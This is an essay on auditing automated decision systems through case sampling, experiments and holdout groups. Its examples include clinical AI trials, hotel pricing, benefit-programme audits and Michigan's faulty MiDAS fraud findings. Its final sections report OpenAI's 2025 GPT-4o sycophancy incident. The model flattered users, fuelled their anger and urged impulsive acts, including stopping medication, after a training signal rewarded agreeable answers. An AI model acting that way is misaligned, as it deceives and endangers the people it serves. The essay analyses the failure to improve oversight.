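Better decisions don't necessarily lead to measurably better outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691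 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After statistical adjustment the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase. Independent reviewers found no sign that the tool was unsafe.

One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). By contrast, reviewing about 750 visits per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57 to 49 percent, if the visits were independent. Reviewing decisions can therefore detect a change much sooner than tracking outcomes can, but the organisation has to assume that fewer errors will eventually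 mean less harm.

### When a randomised test misleads

Randomising guests can give the wrong answer if they compete for the same rooms. Suppose 20 people want to visit a hotel with 10 vacant rooms. Of these, 10 would book at €130 and 16 would book at €100. The hotel would fill all 10 rooms at either price, earning €1,300 if everyone sees €130 and €1,000 if everyone sees €100.

Now the hotel runs an experiment and shows each price to 10 people. On average, 8 want a room at €100 and 5 want one at €130, which makes 13 people for 10 rooms. If the rooms go to them in random order, the €100 group brings in about €615 and the €130 group €500. The lower price seems better, but charging it to everyone would bring in €300 less than charging everyone €130. Johari, Page and Weintraub prove in *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) that standard price experiments can get the direction of the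 effect on profit wrong in this way. Using published estimates from Airbnb, they conclude that this may happen often enough to concern companies.

The same competition can distort a comparison of cancellations or complaints, because one group's bookings affect which rooms are left for the other. The hotel can reduce the problem by assigning whole arrival dates to each pricing method, though some guests will still switch between neighbouring dates.

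### Keeping a group without the system

Some harms take longer to appear than an experiment lasts. A company can look for them by withholding the system for a long time from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout group. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes a strict version in which some users never receive new features. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) proposes holdout groups for social media companies, with comparisons every six or twelve months and exemptions for changes that would be unethical to withhold, such as a fix for a dangerous fault.

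*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Experiments at these companies typically last three days to three months. The experts agreed that no other method fully replaces a well-run long-term experiment. They gave an example from Facebook, which had ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

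Such reversals appear to be rare. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of 200 experiments. But the workshop identified content quality, aggressive charging in games, and pricing as areas where reversals are more common. In these areas a company can also easily raise a short-term figure at its customers' expense, so auditors have particular reason to want a holdout.

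To run a holdout, engineers have to maintain the old version, and some customers miss out on improvements. The results can also be hard to interpret. If a company changes its system 50 times in a year, the holdout measures only the combined effect of all 50 changes. Reviewers can help by sampling cases from both groups and comparing the kinds of harm they find.

### Re-running a single decision

An auditor who can use the system directly can change one input, run the decision again and see whether the output changes. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies this idea to software that scores job applicants:

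1. Record the applicant's score and whether it clears the cut-off.
2. Change protected characteristics, such as sex and race, to those of the group that the software favours. Leave everything else alone.
3. Score the applicant again.
4. Flag the case if the decision changes.

In Barach's example, a woman over 40 from a racial minority scored 28.1 and the software rejected her. With her sex, age and race all changed, the score was 66.3 and she would have advanced. To find out how much each characteristic mattered, an auditor would have to change them separately as well. Barach estimates their contributions with a simpler model, but the estimates add up to only about 21.5 points of the 38-point difference.

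The "applicants" were records from a US census dataset, and advancing meant having a predicted income above $50,000. Barach trained the scoring model, so the results don't show how commercial hiring software behaves. The protected characteristics kept 0.9 percent of the test records from advancing. Reviewing the 5 percent of records whose scores changed most would have found 55 percent of these cases, compared with 6 percent for a random sample. This result is partly due to the method's design, because it ranks cases by the same re-scoring that defines a harmed applicant.

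The method also misses indirect discrimination. After Barach reversed every flagged decision, women still advanced only 45 percent as often as men, up from 8 percent before the reversals. Men and women in the data differed in education and working hours, so the model could still disadvantage women through those inputs.

Re-running a decision gives strong evidence about why the system produced an output, but it can't establish what people would have done next. The hotel could learn that its software would have charged €150 instead of €165 without the concert in its data, but it still wouldn't know whether the guest would have kept the booking at €150. If the system's answers vary between runs, as those of AI agents often do, the auditor has to re-run the decision many times both with and without the change.

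### Separating the routes to a cancellation

An experiment can show that a system increased cancellations without showing how. Öztan, van Havre and colleagues (2018), in *Mediation Analysis in Online Experiments at Booking.com*, consider a text box that explains a property's policies before guests book. If cancellations per visitor fall, guests may have understood the terms better, or the box may have put people off booking, leaving fewer bookings to cancel.

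Mediation analysis divides the total effect into two parts. The indirect effect works through another behaviour, here the number of bookings. The direct effect is the rest:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

The invented hotel's new booking page, for example, raised bookings from 100 to 110 and cancellations from 15 to 27.5. Of the 12.5 added cancellations, the 10 extra bookings would account for only 1.5 at the old cancellation rate of 15 percent. The other 11 come from the rise in that rate to 25 percent across all 110 bookings. Because the higher rate is the page's main problem, the hotel should look for something on the page that misleads guests.

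This simple division can give a misleading result when the page changes who books. Öztan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on 100,000 visitors, 40 percent of them business travellers. A new feature raises business travellers' bookings from one each to three and has no effect on anyone else. Business travellers cancel 14 percent of their bookings and others 7 percent, with or without the feature, so the true direct effect is zero. Yet cancellations per booking rise from about 10 to 12 percent overall, because business travellers make up a larger share of the bookings.

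The researchers compared three analyses. The plain experiment showed 384 extra cancellations a day. A regression that adjusted for the number of bookings still wrongly attributed 65 a day directly to the feature. Their preferred method uses one model to predict bookings and another to predict cancellations from bookings and the feature. Both models account for whether the visitor is travelling for business. This method estimated direct effects of about 6 cancellations a day for business travellers and 1 for other visitors, neither distinguishable from zero.

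The method depends on two assumptions, together known as sequential ignorability. First, who sees the feature must be random, which a randomised experiment guarantees. Second, among visitors who saw the same version and have the same recorded background, nothing else can influence both how much they book and how much they cancel. The experiment doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't randomise how much visitors book. The second assumption would fail, for example, if business travel affected both bookings and cancellations and Booking.com didn't know who was travelling for business.

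No data can prove that the second assumption holds, but analysts can calculate how the answer would change if a hidden factor linked bookings and cancellations more or less strongly. When the analysis of simulated data included business travel, the estimated direct effect remained compatible with zero at every assumed strength. When the analysis left out business travel, the conclusion depended heavily on the assumed strength. Because the data were simulated, the paper demonstrates a method but provides no evidence about why Booking.com's real customers cancel.

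### From a suspicion to a measurement

Case review is best for suggesting what the harm is and how it might come about, and experiments are best for measuring how much of it the system causes. Penda combined the two. Notes on individual cases had shown that clinicians ignored good advice, so Penda defined a measure of this, the share of visits that ended with one of the tool's most serious (red) warnings unresolved. In the experiment, that share fell to about 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. Penda had also coached the first group and shown them how they ranked against colleagues, so the experiment measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

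Case review was then useful again, to check whether the new figure reflected the quality of care. Clinicians might have learned to write notes that satisfied the software without treating patients any better. The blind reviewers found diagnostic errors in 46 percent of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis and 21 percent of those that ended with none. But the error rate for the choice of tests was about 30 percent whatever the tool's final warning. A guardrail based on these warnings would therefore help detect diagnostic errors but not errors in the choice of tests.

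## Benefit programmes that sample both payments and denials

US unemployment insurance pays a weekly benefit to people who have lost their jobs. The states run it under federal supervision and re-investigate random samples of their own decisions in an audit called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. The audit has covered payments since 1988 and denials since August 2001. It is much older than today's AI systems, but it is a good test of the methods described so far because a denied claim is a refusal whether a clerk or a computer decides it.

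### How the unemployment audit works

According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, the ten states with the smallest workloads review 360 payments a year and the others 480. Each state also reviews 150 denials of each of three kinds:

- In a monetary denial, the state finds that the claimant earned or worked too little beforehand.
- In a separation denial, the problem is how the job ended, for example because the claimant quit.
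- In a nonseparation denial, the problem is something else, such as not looking for work or not reporting income.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook No. 395, 5th Edition* (2009) explains how states draw the cases. Each week, software lists all eligible decisions and picks cases at a fixed interval from a random starting point. To choose 4 cases from 118, for instance, it divides 118 by 4 to get an interval of 29.5, starts at case 8 and then picks cases 38, 67 and 97. The software sorts payments by amount, so the fixed interval guarantees a mix of small and large ones. The department supplies the random starting numbers, which makes it harder for a state to choose convenient cases.

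The U.S. Department of Labor also checks the list of payments from which each state draws its sample. Under its *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), a state's results carry a warning if the dollars on that list differ too much from the payments the state reports elsewhere.

State investigators then rebuild each case from fresh evidence. They contact the claimant, former employers and others who may know something relevant, such as a doctor or union. For a payment, they check past wages, the reason for the job loss, the search for work and any other income that week. They record some facts as they stood both before and after the investigation, and note what caused each error and who was responsible. In Florida, for example, 39 percent of the dollars paid in the year to June 2023 were overpayments, and the agency was at least partly responsible for most of them.

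States wait two weeks before sampling monetary denials, which are denials for low earnings. In a pilot, some claimants became eligible soon after such a denial, when records of their wages from other states or federal jobs arrived. Without the delay, auditors would have spent time on denials that the states were already correcting.

Each kind of denial has its own sample, so the number of denials that one sampled case represents varies widely. In the year to June 2014, Michigan reviewed 150 denials of each kind. Each monetary denial in the sample represented about 510 denials, and each nonseparation denial about 2,020. An estimated 34.4 percent of monetary denials, 8.1 percent of separation denials and 11.9 percent of nonseparation denials were wrong. Michigan's estimated overall rate is 14.7 percent when each kind is weighted by its number of denials, compared with 18.1 percent for a simple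 average of the three rates.

### What the denials revealed

The U.S. Department of Labor's *1205-0245 Supporting Statement Part B* gives national results for the year to June 2023:

| | Decisions reviewed | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 23,311 | 14.3% of dollars overpaid, 0.6% underpaid |
| Monetary denials | 7,469 | 11.3% wrong |
| Separation denials | 7,719 | 11.1% wrong |
| Nonseparation denials | 7,726 | 12.9% wrong |

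The denial samples show that states make many mistakes against claimants. This is not apparent from the payment sample alone, in which overpayments are common and underpayments are rare. States issued about 6.1 million denials that year, so these rates imply roughly 743,000 wrong ones. In about one in six of these cases, the state had corrected the mistake or the claimant had won on appeal before the audit ended.

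The programme's official accuracy measure leaves out wrongful denials, so they are a hidden side effect if it is the main metric. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*, the improper payment rate consists of overpayments plus underpayments. If a state wrongly denies a claim, it makes no payment, so the rate doesn't rise.

The department doesn't estimate how much money wrongly denied claimants lose. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, cites a 1998 pilot study that put the loss at over 3 percent of regular state benefits. If that share still held in the year to June 2023, claimants would have lost about $800 million, more than five times the underpayments the audit measured. This figure is at most a rough guide because the pilot study is so old.

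The denial sample also helps explain why states refuse people who qualify. To decide whether someone has earned enough, states normally count wages from a one-year period that leaves out the most recent months. Many states must check more recent wages if the claimant falls short. O'Rourke reports that the department found only 39 percent of claimants denied for low earnings in those states had received a decision based on this second check. A sample of payments couldn't show how often states skip the check for people they turn away.

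The causes vary by state. In Georgia, 35 percent of monetary denials were wrong, and incorrect wage records accounted for nearly all the errors. Only half of Georgia's paid claims had correct wage records, which hinted at the problem, but the payment sample couldn't show how many people the state had refused as a result. In California, investigators found an error in 97 percent of monetary denials, but only 26 percent of the denials were wrong, because the state often mishandled the check of recent wages for people who would have failed it anyway. Reporting only the 97 percent would greatly exaggerate the harm, though the faulty procedure still needed repair.

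### Weaknesses of the unemployment audit

Investigators check a payment on every ground but a denial only on the ground the state gave. If a state denies a claim because the person quit, the investigator checks whether the person did quit and whether that justified the denial, but not whether the person had also failed to look for work. So a denial can count as wrong even if the claimant would have received nothing for some other reason. The 743,000 wrong denials are decisions, not people, since one claimant can receive several. The payment rate is a share of dollars while the denial rates are shares of decisions, so comparing 14 percent with 11 percent does not show that states treat applicants too generously.

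More seriously, investigators often complete cases without interviewing the claimant. In the 2024 reporting year, they did so in 19 percent of payment cases, compared with 56 percent of monetary denials, 50 percent of separation denials and 41 percent of nonseparation denials. People refused benefits have less reason to answer, and some have moved or found work.

The department argues that employers and official records usually supply the missing information. This is plausible for monetary denials, which depend mainly on wages, but less convincing when a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended. The investigator may then hear only from the employer, so the audit may miss some wrong separation denials.

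Missing interviews can also affect the payment results. In the year to June 2023, investigators found errors in 25 percent of payments to claimants who didn't respond, compared with 14 percent for those who did. People with something to hide may be less willing to reply. But claimants have to supply information to stay eligible, so some of the difference may arise because failing to answer the audit's questionnaire can itself affect their right to the payment.

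How investigators contact people also affects how much overpayment they find. In 1991 the department tested telephone interviews in four states. They cost about half as much as interviews in person, but in three of the states they uncovered only 60 percent as much overpayment. Investigators now conduct fewer than 1 percent of interviews in person. Since 2008 they have had to compare sampled payments with a national database of newly hired workers, which may reveal some errors that a phone interview would miss.

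The payment sample consists of weeks of benefit rather than people, so it over-represents people who are out of work for a long time. This doesn't distort the estimated share of money wrongly paid, but an analyst who used the raw sample to describe the typical claimant would overstate how long claimants are out of work. The sample also excludes temporary programmes, such as the emergency benefits created during the pandemic, so the regular results don't apply to them.

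Finally, a sample of 150 gives an imprecise rate for a single state. Michigan's rate of 11.9 percent for nonseparation denials had a margin of 7.9 points, so the true rate could plausibly have been from about 4 to 20 percent. The national rates are more precise, with margins below 1 point.

### Food assistance and the cost of a high error rate

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP, helps people on low incomes buy food. The federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits while the states decide who receives them. States review one random sample of households that receive benefits and another of cases they denied, suspended or closed. Federal staff then check some of the states' reviews.

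A state can owe the federal government money if its payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments, is well above the national average for two years in a row. Errors found in the sample of denials count toward a separate rate that carries no such penalty. States therefore have a financial reason to correct benefit amounts in either direction, but much less reason to worry about eligible households they have turned away.

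Penalties also give states a reason to influence the review. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, used to pay bonuses for low error rates too. In 2015 its inspector general said that some states had used consultants or internal committees to reduce the errors they reported. Once reviewers had found an error, they gave the case extra scrutiny, looking for grounds to reduce the error or drop the case. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their reviews on a consultant's advice. Texas later agreed to pay about $15 million over similar allegations.

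Dropping a few cases can greatly change the reported error rate. Suppose a state reviews 1,000 households and finds errors in 100, a rate of 10 percent. If it excludes 40 of the cases with errors as "incomplete", it can report 60 errors in 960 cases, or 6.25 percent. A second reviewer who checks only the remaining cases may find every verdict correct. An auditor also has to examine the excluded cases and find out why reviewers dropped them.

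The Department of Agriculture considered the problem serious enough that it published no national payment error rate for 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.66 percent for 2014 and 6.30 percent for 2017, the next year with a published rate. Some of the rise may reflect real changes in accuracy, but the 2014 figure was probably too low.

A federal budget law passed in July 2025 raises the stakes considerably. As enacted, it requires states to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits from October 2027 if their payment error rate is 6 percent or more:

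| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

For a state that distributes $1 billion in benefits a year, an increase in the error rate from 9.9 to 10 percent would raise the annual bill from $100 million to $150 million. But a simple random sample of 1,000 households with a 10 percent error rate would have a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, so chance in the selection of cases could determine who pays the extra $50 million.

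Several states are close to a threshold. NCDHHS's *State-Reported Summary Data, Active Cases* (2026), a table from North Carolina's health department, gives provisional rates for the 2026 fiscal year of 10.00 percent in Texas, 9.76 percent in California and 9.58 percent nationally. These are the states' own results, and the final rates may differ after federal checks.

The law gives states a strong reason to make fewer mistakes, which could benefit taxpayers and underpaid households. It could also encourage states to refuse anyone whose case is hard to verify. Suppose a state approves 1,000 households for equal benefits and 90 of them are ineligible, so its payment error rate is 9 percent. The 1,000 include 100 households with irregular incomes, of which 80 are eligible and 20 are not. If the state refuses all 100, it has 70 errors among 900 households, or 7.8 percent, and its share of the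 costs falls from 10 to 5 percent. The refusals prevent 20 wrongful payments, but 80 eligible households lose their food assistance.

It is too early to know how many states will respond this way. The denial sample could provide evidence, but the separate rate for denials also counts procedural faults such as unclear notices. To measure the harm, a state would have to report wrongful refusals separately and compare them with those from before the law.

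### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) wrongly accused people of cheating on unemployment benefits. Government Technology reported that the software ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and judged cases from as far back as 2007. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million, so a manager who judged the system by money collected would have considered it a great success.

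The people it accused had little chance to respond. According to the Michigan League for Public Policy, the state didn't explain in its notices why it suspected fraud, and some people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. By then the state had re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93 percent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

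MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) describes a later, wider review of 62,784 fraud findings, affecting 49,910 people, in which the computer had played some part and nobody had appealed. The state reversed about 44,000 of them, including 85 percent of the 40,195 that the software had made alone. That leaves about 10,000 reversals among the other 22,589, or roughly 44 percent. This is close to the 47.5 percent in a progress report from earlier that year, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

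Human involvement was associated with far fewer mistakes, although the cases may also have differed in other ways. More than four in ten findings were still wrong when a person was involved. All 62,784 findings were accepted decisions, and an audit based on appeals would have missed them all.

### What the existing samples covered

Michigan was auditing random samples of payments and denials throughout this period. Whether those samples could include a MiDAS fraud finding depends on what kind of decision the state had recorded. The U.S. Department of Labor's *BAM Questions*, a set of answers for state auditors, and the department's 2009 handbook give these rules:

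| Decision in a fraud case | In the frame for denials? |
|---|---|
| Disqualifying the claimant from benefits as a penalty for fraud | Yes |
| Denying benefits on the underlying issue, such as being unavailable for work | Yes |
| Ordering the claimant to repay earlier benefits | No |
| Sending an overpayment notice about earnings the claimant does not contest | No |
| Changing an earlier decision | No |
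| Deciding an appeal | No |

On paper, then, the sampling frame included MiDAS's fraud penalties but not its demands for repayment. Excluding uncontested earnings is particularly troubling because people who never saw a notice couldn't contest it. If Michigan treated silence as agreement, the audit would have missed some of the people least able to defend themselves.

Even the findings that belonged in the frame had no separate stratum, because they counted as nonseparation denials, along with cases about job searches, missed appointments and many other matters. According to U.S. Department of Labor figures for July 2013 to June 2014, which include the first nine months of MiDAS, Michigan sampled 150 of 303,293 such denials. It found 11.9 percent to be wrong, slightly below the national rate of 14.1 percent, so the figure would not have alarmed a federal official.

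A rough calculation shows that the problem could easily have gone unnoticed in the total. If MiDAS produced its 53,633 findings at a steady pace, it made about 22,000 in those nine months. If all of them had been in the sampling frame, they would have made up about 7 percent of nonseparation denials, or about 11 of the 150 sampled cases, and about 10 of those 11 would have been wrong. The published error rate of 11.9 percent corresponds to about 18 wrong denials in the sample, so more than half of them, or none, could have been false fraud findings.

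Investigators re-examined a random sample of 480 Michigan payments from the same year and attributed 3.4 percent of the dollars to fraud, close to the national 3.2 percent. Fraud did not appear unusually common in Michigan, yet the penalty fund was growing more than twentyfold. Both figures could have been accurate, since MiDAS also searched old cases and the state charged penalties on top of repayment. But the mismatch was a good reason to look at the fraud findings themselves.

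### Why ten cases would have been enough

Suppose Michigan had made automated fraud findings a separate stratum and investigated ten at random each month. With a 93 percent error rate, the chance that at least eight of the first ten would prove wrong was 97 percent. If only 10 percent of all findings had been wrong, the chance would have been less than one in a million. Eight wrong findings out of ten would leave the exact error rate uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 44 to 97 percent, but even a rate near the bottom of that range would be reason enough to stop the system.

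Samples this small work only because the error rate was so high. If 5 percent of findings had been wrong, a sample of ten would have had a 60 percent chance of containing no errors. Among the findings in which people took part, a sample of ten would probably have included four or five errors, enough to justify a larger sample.

The extra work would have been modest. Michigan audits about 18 claims a week, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement (BAM) Program*, so ten more a month would add about an eighth to its caseload. Auditors are expected to complete nearly all cases within 90 days, so auditing ten findings from October 2013 could have given an answer by the end of January 2014. If the pace of findings was steady, about four-fifths of the 53,633 were still to come at that point.

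The investigators would have needed new evidence, because MiDAS had already compared the records on file. Someone had to ask the worker and the employer whether an apparent contradiction was a lie, a misunderstanding or a mistake in the data.

Michigan would also have had to act on what an audit found. In April 2014 an administrative law judge ruled that one fraud finding had resulted from a "glitch" in MiDAS, according to Government Technology. The system kept making findings without human backup for another 15 months.

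## Running the review and acting on what it finds

To avoid a delay like Michigan's, an organisation should settle who has to respond to a bad result, and what they may do about it, before it draws its first sample. The invented hotel could review the 10,000 recommendations its system makes from January to March, for arrivals up to the end of June, as follows:

1. In the first week of April, the finance controller takes the full list of decisions from the pricing system's log, checks the total and draws 400 cases.
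2. During April, a front-desk supervisor and a revenue manager from another hotel judge each decision on the information available at the time, using the review form. They both read 100 of the cases, so that the hotel can measure how often they agree.
3. Thirty days after each arrival date, the controller adds what happened, and the reviewers answer the remaining questions.
4. In early August, the controller reports to the general manager, who has two weeks to reply in writing with what the hotel will change, who will do it and by when.

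If reviewers come across something serious in April, they report it that day.

### Who reviews and who can stop the system

The hotel judges its revenue manager by booked revenue, so the manager doesn't draw the sample or decide which cases count as harmful. The same conflict of interest biased the food-assistance reviews. But the manager knows why the prices look as they do, so the reviewers should ask the manager for facts and write down the answers.

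The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for large US banks, recommends "effective challenge" by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to get things changed. Few people have all three qualities. At the hotel, the visiting revenue manager understands pricing, the front-desk supervisor knows what goes wrong during a stay, and the general manager can order a change. The supervisor isn't neutral, since fewer difficult guests would make the front desk's work easier, which is one reason to have two reviewers. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of a check depends on its rigour rather than on the organisation chart, so a hotel without an audit department can still run a proper review.

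The general manager can change or stop the system. The duty manager can also suspend a class of prices for up to seven days, because a harmful rate could do a lot of damage over one weekend. The hotel needs a recent price list ready to load, because without one both managers will be reluctant to use these powers.

### When to review and what to compare

There is no established rule for how often to review. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece by an executive promoting his own framework, reports that the US standards institute NIST still treats the right frequency as an open question. The article recommends a regular schedule that fits the risk, plus extra reviews after events such as a change in the model or its data, a jump in overrides or complaints, or a new product.

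A quarterly review is a reasonable compromise for the hotel. With a yearly review, a fault could continue for more than a year, while a monthly one would triple the cost or leave too few cases each time. When the supplier releases a new version, the controller also draws 100 of its first decisions and makes the two versions separate strata in the next full sample, so that good results from the old version don't hide bad ones from the new.

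The reviewers then compare the weighted rate of harm with the last round's. A rise from 5.3 to 7 percent could easily be chance, since the margin of error on the difference between two such samples is about 3.7 points. The reviewers may also have become stricter. To check, the controller can slip in 40 cases from the previous round and see whether they get the same verdicts.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

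The hotel should write down its thresholds before drawing the sample, because once the results are in, the revenue manager will be tempted to argue that they fall just short. Last time, reviewers found harm in 6 of the 150 accepted decisions, or 4 percent. For the next 150, the rule could be:

- If reviewers find harm in 9 to 11 cases, the controller draws 150 new ones, and the hotel judges that second sample on its own.
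- If they find harm in 12 or more, the general manager must repair or restrict the system within two weeks, or explain in writing why not.
- If they find one case of serious harm, such as a wheelchair user who couldn't get into the room, the general manager hears about it the same day.

If the true rate is still 4 percent, a sample will reach 12 by chance only about 2 percent of the time. But if the rate has doubled to 8 percent, a sample will reach 12 only slightly more than half the time, so a hotel using this threshold alone would often miss the change. If the hotel draws a second sample whenever the count reaches 9, it will do so about 85 percent of the time when the rate has doubled, and unnecessarily in about one round in eight when the rate is still 4 percent.

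Some findings won't be covered by any threshold. Suppose the reviewers notice that the cheapest rooms now go mostly to people who book after midnight, and can't tell whether this harms anyone. They should be able to send the general manager a short note, which the manager has to answer within ten days. The manager might ask them to read 50 more cases.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Invented hotel case |
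|---|---|---|
| Change the target | The headline metric itself rewards the harm. | The new booking page brings more bookings and more cancellations, so the hotel counts completed stays instead. |
| Add a guardrail metric | Staff can name the harm and count it in every case. | The hotel sets a limit of one cot complaint per 100 family bookings. |
| Restrict a class of decisions | The harm is concentrated in cases that staff can recognise beforehand. | A manager has to approve the cheap weekend rate for groups. |
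| Compensate | Particular people have already lost something. | Families who had to change rooms at night get a refund. |
| Withdraw the system | The harm is serious, and nobody can tell which decisions will cause it. | The system sells rooms the hotel doesn't have, on dates that follow no pattern. |

The hotel will often need several of these. It can restrict the family rate today, refund the families this week and change the target next quarter, once it has worked out what else the new target would reward.

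A restriction can also depend on the size of a change. Hospitality Net's *AI Tools in Revenue Management Are Co-Pilots, Not Autopilots* describes a manager who accepted a recommendation to cut weekend rates by £35 without looking at the data behind it. The software had missed a citywide conference announced two days earlier, and the weekend closed well below the expected pace of sales. The article doesn't identify the hotel, so the case is best treated as an illustration. The article suggests that a named manager should check the data before approving any change above a threshold such as £20 or 5 percent. This rule would do little good if the manager only had to click to approve, since the managers Garcia and colleagues studied copied the largest recommendations most often.

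The hotel's reviewers found six harmful accepted decisions in the sample and estimated that there were about 280 in total, so refunding only the guests in the sample would leave out nearly everyone harmed. Once the reviewers know the cause, the hotel can search all its records for similar cases, such as every booking that put a baby in a small double room. Michigan eventually did this when it re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings.

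Before withdrawing a system, the hotel should compare it with what would replace it. If 5 percent of the system's prices cause harm and 6 percent of the managers' own prices do, withdrawing the system would make things slightly worse for guests.

### Checking a repair

Suppose the supplier changes the software to account for room size. The hotel first re-runs the old cases to see whether the system still offers those families rooms that are too small. This is quick, but a developer who knew the old cases could have fixed only those, so the hotel also samples new family bookings. If 12 of 100 bookings led to a room change before the repair and 3 of 100 did afterwards, the improvement is 9 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 16.

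The class of decisions that looked worst in one round will usually look better in the next, even if nobody repairs anything. Suppose the hotel has ten room types, each with a true harm rate of 5 percent, and reviews 40 decisions for each. On average, the worst of the ten will show about 4 harmful cases by chance. In the next round the same room type will show about 2, and the hotel may credit the drop to a repair that did nothing. It can avoid this mistake by taking a second sample from that room type before the repair and using it as the baseline.

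The fix may also have replaced one harm with another. If the software now offers families only the larger, more expensive rooms, complaints about cots will stop, but some families may no longer be able to afford the hotel. Those families won't appear in a sample of family bookings, so the hotel also has to check how many families look at its prices and leave.

### When reviewers are uneasy and the figures are good

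In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company checked such updates mainly through automatic tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with expert staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the new model, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

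OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

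The user trial was poorly suited to catch this. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and the trial. The company's release checks also included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

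OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds to block a release, even if it had only qualitative evidence and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI made these promises within days of the failure, so they don't show how it acted the next time its testers were uneasy.

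The case for giving testers a veto relies partly on hindsight. The testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar concerns about updates that turned out well.

Suppose 5 of every 100 updates would do serious harm that the figures miss. Testers feel uneasy about 3 of those 5 and about 14 of the 95 harmless ones. An update that makes them uneasy therefore has about an 18 percent chance of being harmful, compared with 5 percent for updates in general. If the company cancelled all 17, it would lose 14 good updates to stop 3 bad ones. But an 18 percent chance of serious harm is too high to ignore, and delaying all 17 for a week to investigate would be much less wasteful than cancelling them.

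The team should spend the week turning the testers' unease into something people can test. Each tester first writes down what seemed wrong, with examples, before talking to the others. Someone then collects cases that would reveal the suspected fault. For GPT-4o, these might have been 200 messages in which a user describes a bad plan. Reviewers read the old and new models' replies without knowing which is which, and count how often each model endorses the plan. If the old model does so 30 times and the new one 60, the unease was justified, regardless of the ratings.

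If the week produces nothing, a named person still has to decide whether to release the update. When the possible harm is small and reversible, releasing it to a few users and watching closely seems reasonable. When the harm could be severe, as with a model that people consult about their health, the company should keep the old version until it understands what the testers noticed. The invented hotel is closer to the first case, so if its reviewers dislike a new rate but can't say why, the hotel can try the rate on a few dates.

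### Reports from the people affected

Users noticed the GPT-4o problem quickly. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* describes how they posted examples online of the model supporting conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. But this harm was unusually easy to publicise, because it affected almost everyone and the examples were funny or shocking. A fault that affects a small group and produces dull examples would attract little attention on social media.

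The paper therefore proposes permanent channels where anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience. Whoever runs the channel would act if the reports form certain patterns. The paper cites VAERS, the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Officials investigate a problem if reports of it are too frequent compared with how often it normally occurs.

Reports and samples make up for each other's weaknesses. Guests can report harms that are too rare for the sample or that the hotel never recorded, but three complaints about cots could mean that 30 families were affected or 3,000. Whenever the hotel gets three similar reports in a month, it could review 50 random cases of that kind to estimate how common the problem is. It should also take reports from staff and from people who gave up on booking.

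### The objections

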